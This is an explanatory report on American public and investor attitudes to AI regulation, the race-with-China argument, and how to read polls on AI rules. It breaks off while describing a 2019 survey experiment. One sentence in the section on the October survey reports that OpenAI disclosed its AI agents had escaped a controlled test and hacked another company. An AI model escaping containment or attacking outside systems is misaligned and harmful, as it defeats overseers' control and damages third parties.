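# Public and investor attitudes to AI regulation, and the rivalry between the United States and China

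## What is at issue when people say rivalry with China holds back AI regulation?

AI regulation is the body of law and policy that governs how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are in the United States or China, and both governments treat the technology as a source of national power. Since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about falling behind Chinese competitors, American executives have argued that China will overtake the United States if it imposes binding rules on its own developers. Many American officials and investors now agree and favour light-touch regulation, which relies on voluntary commitments and existing law and adds few binding duties for developers.

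People who say that rivalry with China holds back AI regulation may be defending what governments do or only describing it. The law professor Gilad Abiri, for instance, thinks that rivalry has weakened AI rules and that this is a serious mistake.

### Who makes the rules, and who lobbies over them

The White House directs federal agencies through executive orders, and it has mostly favoured light rules since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Congress can pass binding national law, but even narrow attempts have failed over the years, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). States have passed their own laws, such as Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination".

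China's central government sets national plans for AI. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, writes and enforces the rules for chatbots and similar services.

The leading labs are the companies that build frontier models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The investors behind the American labs include venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and large companies such as Microsoft, which has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some of them also spend on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates friendly to AI, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. (Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.)

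### The race argument

David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, gave about the plainest version in June 2026. An "FDA for AI", meaning an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could lose the United States the race, Sacks said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and added that "every month counts". Spelled out, the race argument is a chain of claims:

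1. Strict rules slow the developers who have to follow them.
2. China would not slow its own developers.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks that light rules leave in place.
4. Therefore American rules should stay light.

Regulation can slow AI developers, as it has in China. Companies there must register their models and test them before release. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that some waited several months for approval and others gave up on generative AI. But the tests include thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, and a model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". These delays are therefore a poor guide to how long an American lab would need to test, for example, whether its model could help someone make bioweapons. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that clear rules can speed companies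 up, because uncertainty about liability paralyses them. Much of the research on this point concerns environmental rules, though, so it applies to software only by analogy.

Whether China would slow down is harder to know, because the claim that it wouldn't rests on two guesses: that China is racing toward the same goal, and that it would keep going if the United States held back. Some scholars doubt the first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention superintelligence. But China spent the first half of 2026 closing the gap with American labs, according to Hajdari (2026), in *As the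 West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. Even if China is not racing today, it might treat an American pause as an opportunity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that China might start racing because Americans keep insisting that it already is.

The claim about which outcome is worse is partly a judgment of value. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" in the field was China getting ahead, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). Much also depends on how long a lead lasts. Abiri notes that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that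 dropping safeguards gives an advantage that soon disappears. The same figures can also support the argument against safeguards, since a small lead is easier to lose.

The argument also depends on what counts as a lead. American investors have bet on frontier models, while China has invested more narrowly in manufacturing and consumer products, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from CSIS, another Washington think tank. Sacks has defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is about market share more than capability. A rule that delays one frontier model by a month might matter much less if the countries are competing over manufacturing than if they are competing over capability.

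Someone who accepts all of this still need not oppose every rule, because some rules would delay American companies much less than others. In 2026 Trump signed an order for voluntary government review of some advanced models, which ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes as 30-day oversight before release. If the review were compulsory and held up every American release for the full 30 days, the delay would be between a ninth and a sixth of the lead that Sacks estimates. It would not grow with each new model as long as training continued during the review. A licensing process that took a year would use up the whole lead, while a duty to report incidents might cause almost no delay.

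### Three things that people call AI regulation

Safety rules legally require developers to take steps to prevent serious harm, such as testing models before release, undergoing outside audits and reporting incidents. For example, California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety tests of powerful models. Opponents told Californians that the bill would let China take the lead.

Rules on uses mostly govern what people do with a model rather than the model itself. They cover privacy, jobs, children and copyright, although copyright fits less well because it can also limit what developers train on. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked senators for rules on specific uses, while "not regulating the technology itself", at one of the hearings that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses.

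Export controls are legal limits on selling technology abroad, in this case mainly advanced chips. The United States imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022 and added restrictions in 2023 and 2024 (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

Rivalry with China is the usual argument against safety rules but the main argument for export controls. Companies also disagree about the controls. Anthropic wants them tighter, while the chipmaker Nvidia has called them "misguided".

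A person can want more of one kind of rule and less of another. Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), says AI companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation". It also calls for a national framework that protects children and respects copyright. A voter who agreed with all of it could answer a question about "more AI regulation" either way.

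The order is mainly about preemption, where a federal law or policy overrides state laws. Preemption determines who makes the rules, not how strict they are. But as long as Congress has no national standard to replace the state laws, overriding them leaves developers with fewer duties.

### Regulatory competition

Regulatory competition means that governments take each other's rules into account when setting their own, to gain or keep industry, power or influence. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) outlines two ways this can work. Developers may move to places whose rules suit them, and regulators may imitate governments that seem to be doing better.

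Critics of the race argument worry about a race to the bottom, in which each government weakens its rules because the other might, and both end up worse off. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a similar process among companies, which may cut their spending on safety until winning is barely worth it. Game theorists have modelled when this happens.

Competition can also make rules stricter. If a country with a large market sets strict rules, foreign companies may follow them everywhere, because building one version of a product is cheaper than building two. Political scientists call this the California effect, after the state's car-emission standards, or the Brussels effect, after the European Union.

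Governments may also compete to write the rules that others adopt, and this competition can lead to stricter or looser regulation. Bessent has written that AI safety will suffer if any country but the United States gets to "set the global standard". Hajdari reports that China has been building its own international governance body. Yet American officials brought a hands-off standard to a September 2026 meeting of the G20, the group of large economies, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). At the same meeting, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, asked governments to set up safety tests.

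### How to read a poll

In June and July 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 American adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In the results, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68 percent chose "too little". The respondents came from a probability sample, which means that the pollsters recruited them at random from the population. That allows statisticians to calculate how far chance alone might have moved the result. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the margin of error is

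margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people who give an answer and n is the number of people asked. The margin is widest when p is one half, and pollsters usually report that figure. It comes to about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and about 10 for 100. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people.

For 1,320 people the formula gives a margin of error of 2.7 points, but the Center reports 3.48 because of weighting. Pollsters count the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily, which makes the sample here about as precise as an unweighted sample of 790 people. Results for subgroups are less precise, and the 157 independents in the survey have a margin of about 8 points even before weighting. Changes over time are also uncertain. The share who said "too little" rose from 65 to 68 percent after the spring survey, but the Center's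 range for the true change runs from a fall of two points to a rise of seven.

Many polls instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys and whose answers pollsters weight to resemble the population. The margin of error does not apply to such polls, according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' association. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six online samples with 28 known facts about the population, such as voter turnout. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the probability panels were off by 2.6. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error was about 11 points. Some of the opt-in error came from respondents who answered "yes" to nearly everything.

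Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, dispute the lesson. Only two or three of every hundred people invited to a typical probability survey now take part, and they may differ from the rest in ways that weighting cannot correct. One such survey that Enns ran shortly before the 2020 election overstated Joe Biden's lead by more than 16 points. Enns and Marshall work for a firm that sells both probability and opt-in surveys. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026), whose employer runs a probability panel, warn of AI-driven fraud in opt-in samples in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*. When nothing else is known about a poll, a probability sample still seems the safer choice, but it does not guarantee accuracy. Polls about AI rules are especially hard to check, because there is no election or census result to compare them with.

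The wording of a poll question can change the results much more than sampling does. In November 2025 the polling firm Morning Consult asked voters to choose between a single national AI policy and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports that 71 percent chose the national policy and 29 percent chose the state policies. In the same month YouGov asked voters whether Congress should use a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* reports that 19 percent were in favour and 57 percent were against.

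These results conflict less than they seem to. A voter can want a single national policy and still not want Congress to stop states from regulating AI before that policy exists. The YouGov question also mentioned a military spending bill, and some respondents may have disliked the bill itself. In addition, 24 percent of respondents to the YouGov question said they were unsure, while the Morning Consult question had no such option.

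TechNet, a technology industry group, commissioned the first poll. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes blocking state laws, ran the second with YouGov. Each poll's results supported its sponsor's position, which is a reason to read the questionnaire before the press release, though it doesn't make the numbers false. In the TechNet poll, Morning Consult asked its question twice, the second time after a series of statements mostly about the harm of having many state laws. Support for a national policy rose to 75 percent, and TechNet put that figure at the top of its findings.

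Neither poll asked a trade-off question, which would make respondents weigh one good against another, such as safety against a lead over China. A large majority also doesn't tell us much about salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. AI became a major issue in the American elections of 2026, AsiaOne reports, but much of the alarm was about data centres and their effects on farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. Politicians could lose votes over data centres even if voters had no opinion on safety tests.

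## Do Americans want more regulation of AI?

At least five pollsters asked Americans in 2026 whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, or whether they wanted more or stricter regulation. All five found that a majority wanted more.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI regulation twice. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in February and March, 65 percent of adults said the government had done too little, 26 percent said about the right amount and 8 percent said too much. Among Democrats, 77 percent said "too little," compared with 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans. The figure for independents was based on only 115 people, and it fell to 61 percent when the Center later added respondents who had named no party.

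People who dislike AI are more likely to want more regulation, but they are only part of the majority that wants it. In the spring survey, 83 percent of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said "too little", as did 43 percent of those who expected a very positive effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that in the summer survey, 63 percent of heavy AI users gave the same answer, compared with 71 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month.

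Demand for regulation has probably grown a little, as three pollsters each found a small rise. The rise between Annenberg's two surveys could be chance. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent thought the government was not doing enough in March 2026, up from 69 percent in April 2025. That is slightly more than chance would usually produce, if the 2025 sample was about as large. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that the share who wanted more regulation rose six points to 66 percent between December 2025 and October 2026. Opposition to building a data centre nearby grew much faster, from 49 to 61 percent between Annenberg's two surveys.

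The latest survey came out on 2 November, the day before the midterm elections. Researchers at the University of Southern California polled 2,980 people in October, and 76 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). That is higher than the 68 percent Annenberg found in the summer, but it may not be a further rise, because the two surveys used different panels, and that alone can move a result by several points. Support may also have grown in response to the many alarming news stories between the surveys, including OpenAI's disclosure that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company.

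### Is AI moving too fast?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for slower AI development. Trump rejected the idea and said the United States had to keep its lead over China. Several pollsters asked the public about the pace of AI in September and October. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared four of these polls with a Fox News poll from January. The last four columns of the table show the percentage who said that AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop.

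| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample and margin of error | Question | All | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77 | – | – | – |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
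| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Is AI technology in the U.S. developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64 | 76 | – | 54 |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 59 | 64 | 60 | 54 |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55 | 68 | 58 | 41 |

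Quinnipiac published no party figures for this question, and AP-NORC counted independents who lean toward a party with that party.

The highest and lowest figures come from the two questions that look most alike, asked by Quinnipiac and CBS. Both polls asked what AI companies should do, offered the same four basic choices and interviewed people within two weeks of each other. Their results differ by 22 points, and sampling error would explain about 4 of those points.

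Thirty percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop, compared with 12 percent of CBS's, and only 14 percent wanted to keep the current pace, compared with 37 percent. The most likely cause of the difference is the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which Quinnipiac attached to both "stop" and "slow down". The phrase gives a reason for stopping and makes the halt temporary, so a person who would never support a ban can choose "stop".

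The polling method may also explain part of the gap. Quinnipiac's interviewers dial phone numbers at random, whereas CBS used YouGov's online opt-in panel, and some people answer an interviewer differently from an online survey. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of method, a pollster would have to ask each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

YouGov also ran the Economist poll, about two weeks after the one for CBS. In the Economist poll, 71 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, while only 55 percent of CBS respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop. The Economist poll covered only registered voters, but a bigger difference is probably that YouGov asked Economist respondents about the pace of AI and CBS respondents what companies should do. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still not want companies to slow down, perhaps because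 they doubt that it would work or that other countries would do the same. Among Republicans, 59 percent said "too quickly" and 41 percent wanted companies to slow down or stop, so quoting the first number as Republican support for a slowdown overstates that support.

The size of the opposition depends even more on the answers offered. In September, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing, the same share as in the CBS poll. But only 13 percent said it would be a bad thing, while 44 percent of the CBS respondents wanted to keep the current pace or go faster. Almost a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer. Many people without a firm view seem to choose the status quo when a pollster offers it.

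Fox's January poll differs from the others in its date and in asking about the *use* of AI. It found a gap of 10 points between Democrats and Republicans, compared with 22 to 27 points in the autumn polls that published party figures. Between January and the autumn, Democrats began attacking Trump's resistance to regulation in the midterm campaign, so their voters' views may have changed. But a single poll with different wording is a weak baseline for measuring such a change.

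AP-NORC's 64 percent is probably the best single estimate of the five. The polling centre, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, surveyed a probability sample of all adults and let them answer that the pace was about right, which 27 percent did.

### How far the parties agree

In October, Reuters/Ipsos found that 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Polls usually find majorities in both parties, but the gap between the parties varies widely, from 29 points in Quinnipiac's March poll to 13 in Navigator's. In a February Vanderbilt University poll, Republicans were slightly more supportive, with 61 percent in favour of regulating AI compared with 56 percent of Democrats, as Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan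 support for AI regulations* reports. That poll surveyed 1,032 people in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Part of the variation may come from what the polls asked people to judge. Quinnipiac asked whether the government was doing enough, which is partly a question about Trump while he is in the White House, whereas Navigator and Vanderbilt asked about regulation itself. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll fits this explanation, since 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter regulation but only a third said the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The University of Southern California survey fits less well, because it also asked people to judge the government but found a gap of only 18 points.

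Annenberg measured partisanship more directly by asking whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled various issues better than Trump. On regulating AI, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues in the survey.

Democrats and Republicans agree on some goals for the government's approach to AI and differ on others. AP-NORC asked adults how important various goals should be. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Most also gave high importance to economic growth and to limiting environmental harm. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. The parties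 gave similar answers on human control, workers and innovation, but Democrats cared more about the environment, and Republicans cared more about growth and foreign competition.

AP-NORC's respondents could call every goal very important without choosing between them, but the order of the results is still informative. Innovation and competition, the two goals that advocates of light-touch regulation talk about most, came last.

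### Which rules, and who should make them

*Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports a May 2026 *Politico* poll in which only 13 percent of Trump voters said the federal government should stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted the government either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles for companies to work out. Broad principles that companies work out are close to light-touch regulation, so a Trump voter who chose them might oppose compulsory testing. The poll is therefore weak evidence that three quarters of Trump voters want safety rules, though it is good evidence that few want no government role.

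Questions about particular rules avoid this problem, and support for safety rules stays high. In July, about nine in ten adults supported requiring companies to publish their safety test results, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Just as many supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a risky system.

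In the University of Southern California survey, 69 percent of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate data centres. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, only 43 percent of Republicans supported limits on building them, against 69 percent of Democrats. The first survey sampled all adults and the second registered voters, but that can hardly explain the 26-point gap between the Republican figures. For some Republicans, regulating data centres evidently means something other than building fewer, perhaps making their owners pay for the electricity.

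More Americans want federal rules than state ones. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 52 percent said the federal government should take the lead, 15 percent said the states should, and 33 percent were not sure. In the Politico poll, majorities of both Trump voters (59 percent) and Harris voters (51 percent) preferred federal regulation, while about a quarter of each group preferred state regulation.

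That preference does not amount to support for preemption. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, offered voters an option that many polls leave out, which was to let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that half chose this option, another 20 percent would let states keep their own rules indefinitely, and 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI. Even among Republicans, only 20 percent chose the ban. These results help to reconcile the conflicting polls of November 2025.

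Americans agree much less on which body should regulate AI. A poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies found that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to do it, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). But when Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they trusted most from a list, only 33 percent picked a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration. Independent experts from outside government and the industry came first with 48 percent. AI companies and an international organisation got 21 percent each, and 17 percent trusted nobody on the list. The word "bipartisan" probably raised support for an agency in the first poll, while listing alternatives such as independent experts probably lowered it in the second. Together, the polls suggest that most voters would accept an agency but far fewer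 would choose one first.

Some results on this point look contradictory. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, the largest group, 28 percent, chose the tech industry, while 26 percent chose the states and 24 percent chose Congress. Balara (2026) reports in *Fox News Poll* that in May 2026 more than half of voters said the industry should have "a great deal" of responsibility for regulating AI, slightly more than said so of the federal government. Yet 74 percent of adults told Quinnipiac in September that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

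Distrust of government may explain this. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that 63 percent in Fox's January poll lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 39 percent of adults told AP-NORC in September that they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either one. Some voters may also have meant that companies are responsible for behaving well, not that they should write the rules. When Verasight asked about regulations drafted by the industry, 43 percent said that these mainly benefit the companies and 9 percent said that they mainly protect the public.

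### Would people accept a cost?

A sceptic can object that "regulation" sounds prudent and that respondents give nothing up by telling Annenberg the government has done too little. The question also leaves out what the government has done so far. Only 1 percent of people in the spring survey were unsure how to answer it, but a third of the same people could not say which level of government should lead. The form may have made "not sure" easier to choose on the second question. Even so, people seem much surer that they want regulation than of what it should look like.

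In September, a second Quinnipiac report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 86 percent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while nine percent were opposed. When asked without any mention of a slowdown, 91 percent had said that it was important for the country to establish guardrails, so the prospect of a delay seems to have put off few people.

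The majority of adults who want AI to slow down would see a delay as a benefit, so Quinnipiac's question can't show whether they would support standards that had a downside for them. A rough comparison with AP-NORC's poll from the same week suggests that many other adults would accept the delay too. In that poll, 35 percent of adults thought the pace of AI was about right or not fast enough, while only 14 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents failed to support the standards. If both figures hold for the whole population, at least 21 percent of adults are content with the pace of AI, or want it faster, and would still accept standards that slow it down.

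Other pollsters have made people choose between options. In May, Fox asked voters whether AI rules should put more weight on protecting the public interest or on promoting innovation, and 80 percent chose the public interest while 19 percent chose innovation. That is a weak test, since hardly anyone opposes the public interest and many people think innovation serves it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every other policy they were compared with. This is a harder test than asking about a single proposal, because voters had to reject an alternative, but they did not have to give up anything they value.

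A question would be harder to answer if it set stricter safety rules against benefits that people want from AI, such as advances in medical research. In the Annenberg survey, 57 percent of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, far more than for any other area. None of the questions above were about whether people would accept later treatments or slower economic growth in return for stricter safety rules. They also left out the drawback that opponents of regulation raise most often, which is that China might take the lead in AI.

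## Does American support for AI rules hold when China is mentioned?

Support mostly holds. When pollsters have made Americans choose between caution and speed, most have chosen caution, even when the pollsters gave competition with China as the reason to hurry. But support looks weaker when pollsters say outright that the United States could fall behind. In a *Politico* poll of September 2026, the public split on whether AI rules were worth that risk.

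A pollster can mention the danger of China taking the lead in AI as a reason to move quickly, or go further and tell respondents that stricter rules might put China ahead.

### What respondents had to give up

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on American competitiveness in technology, asked American adults about the speed of AI development without naming China. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80 percent wanted the government to keep its safety and data security rules for AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Nine percent wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Among Democrats 88 percent chose the rules, as did 79 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of independents.

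The United States has few binding AI rules to maintain, so some of the 80 percent who wanted rules even if they slowed AI development may have been rejecting deregulation without wanting anything new. In the same survey, 79 percent of adults said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which means that at least 59 percent held both views.

In December 2025, Fox News asked voters whether the top priority of American AI policy should be "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" or "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States". Voters chose careful development by 80 percent to 19 (Fox News, 2025). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports majorities for caution across groups, with Democrats more cautious than Republicans and women more cautious than men.

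Neither answer mentions losing, so a voter could choose careful development here and still expect the United States to stay ahead. Neither answer mentions regulation either, so some voters may have wanted companies to take more care voluntarily.

In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, reported by TIME, 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. On another question, which mentioned China, half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and tests to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23 percent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

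Two years later, the institute told voters that some leaders wanted the government to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials worried about security risks from unreviewed models. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 69 percent wanted the government to focus on safety reviews, while 19 percent wanted it to avoid new requirements and help companies move quickly. This time the parties differed, with 74 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans choosing the reviews. The question was somewhat lopsided, because the safety option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, while the other option mentioned no danger from falling behind.

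In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked more directly about losing the lead to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if that meant "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". Swartz gives no percentages, so it is hard to say how much mentioning China reduced support. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, but those in favor could still be less than half of Republicans.

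In a Change Research poll a year earlier, majorities in every party chose stricter rules even if they would make American companies less competitive globally. Republicans may mind a Chinese lead more than a general loss of competitiveness. Their views may also have changed over the year.

Respondents may find it easier to accept giving up the lead in AI because few of them think the United States has it. In June 2026, only 12 percent of adults said the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Another 36 percent said China was more advanced, 18 percent thought the countries were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. Voters who think China already leads would see no lead to give up, but they might still object to falling further behind, which is closer to what *Politico* asked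 about.

In that poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents split on whether it was acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Trump voters in particular wanted to keep a lead over other countries.

On another question in the same poll, Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to support pausing AI development. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48 percent of adults thought AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause, including 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters. By comparison, 28 percent of Harris voters and 40 percent of Trump voters wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits. The four-point lead for a pause among Trump voters is small enough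 to be chance in a poll of about 2,000 people.

Comparing these polls probably overstates the effect of China on support for caution, which falls from 80 percent to about half as the threat from China becomes more explicit. *Politico* asked about slowing down, which is a bigger step than the safety standards that 86 percent of adults supported in the Quinnipiac University Poll of the same month. Some of the apparent drop therefore comes from the change in policy. Measuring how much would require a poll that holds the policy fixed and varies only what it says about China.

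### Supporting a pause while worrying about the lead

In August 2026 Just Capital, an organisation that promotes responsible business, asked 1,000 adults about a pause and, separately, about its possible drawbacks. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that 72 percent supported pausing or slowing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each model. Support was much higher than the 48 percent in the *Politico* poll, probably because the question gave a reason for the pause, as Quinnipiac's did.

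Respondents also said which of five drawbacks would be a major problem if development paused:

| Possible drawback | All adults | People who opposed a pause |
|---|---|---|
| The United States loses technological or military dominance | 40% | 55% |
| More competition from Chinese models | 33% | 54% |
| Workers at AI companies and builders of infrastructure lose jobs | 30% | 41% |
| A broader economic downturn | 26% | 37% |

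The fifth drawback, the difficulty of getting AI companies in other countries to cooperate, worried 35 percent of all adults.

Dominance came first, but 60 percent of adults did not call its loss a major problem. Many of the 40 percent who did still supported a pause. Since 72 percent of all adults supported one, the overlap must be at least 12 percent of the sample. It is probably much larger, because few adults opposed a pause and only 55 percent of those opponents called the loss of dominance a major problem.

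People who used AI every day were more likely than the average adult to support a pause (78 percent) and to worry about Chinese competition (46 percent). They may know more about AI and so see more at stake on both sides. But the pattern could also come from respondents in Just Capital's non-random sample agreeing with whatever the survey put in front of them, since daily users were also more likely than other adults to call each of the five drawbacks a major problem.

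### How much Americans care about leading

The results of two surveys appear to differ on how much the public values an American lead in AI. Pew Research Center found that 43 percent of adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 34 percent thought it somewhat important and 22 percent not too important or not at all important. The research organisation RAND had asked 2,000 people a similar question in the spring of 2025. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) puts the figure at 72 percent and concludes that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win.

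Most of the gap between RAND's 72 percent and Pew's 43 percent comes from the cutoff each organisation used. RAND's respondents rated the importance of leading from 0, "unimportant", to 10, "critical to U.S. national interest", and the 72 percent are those who answered 6 or more. The comparable group in Pew's survey is the 77 percent who called leadership at least somewhat important. At the top of RAND's scale, 37 percent chose 10 and about 7 percent chose 9, for a total of about 44 percent. That is close to the 43 percent in Pew's survey who answered "extremely" or "very" important.

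The two surveys, taken more than a year apart, therefore found similar results. Around three quarters of Americans would like their country to lead, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a consistent result from the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, in which slightly fewer than half of adults rated competing with China as highly important. RAND's headline overstates its data, because only 37 percent chose 10, the answer that meant "critical".

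The parties differ more over leadership than over most safety rules. In the Pew survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats, including people who lean toward each party, called leadership extremely or very important. Republicans were also less likely than Democrats to think China was ahead (30 percent compared with 43 percent), so a belief that China is winning doesn't explain why they care more.

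Age makes a larger difference. Fifty-six percent of people aged 65 and over called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Among those under 30, 36 percent said it was of little or no importance.

RAND also asked how worried people would be if China became the world leader in AI, and 38 percent chose the highest level of worry. People more familiar with AI valued American leadership more, but they were about as worried about a Chinese lead as everyone else. RAND infers that this worry comes from people's general view of China and has little to do with AI. If so, a poll question that mentions China may partly measure what respondents think of the Chinese government.

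### Does the race argument change people's minds?

To find out whether the race argument persuades anyone, researchers have to compare people who have heard it with similar people who have not. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, ran an experiment of this kind. All respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some read nothing more. The others read one of three short news items, which the researchers assigned at random:

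- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior official at the National Security Council.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

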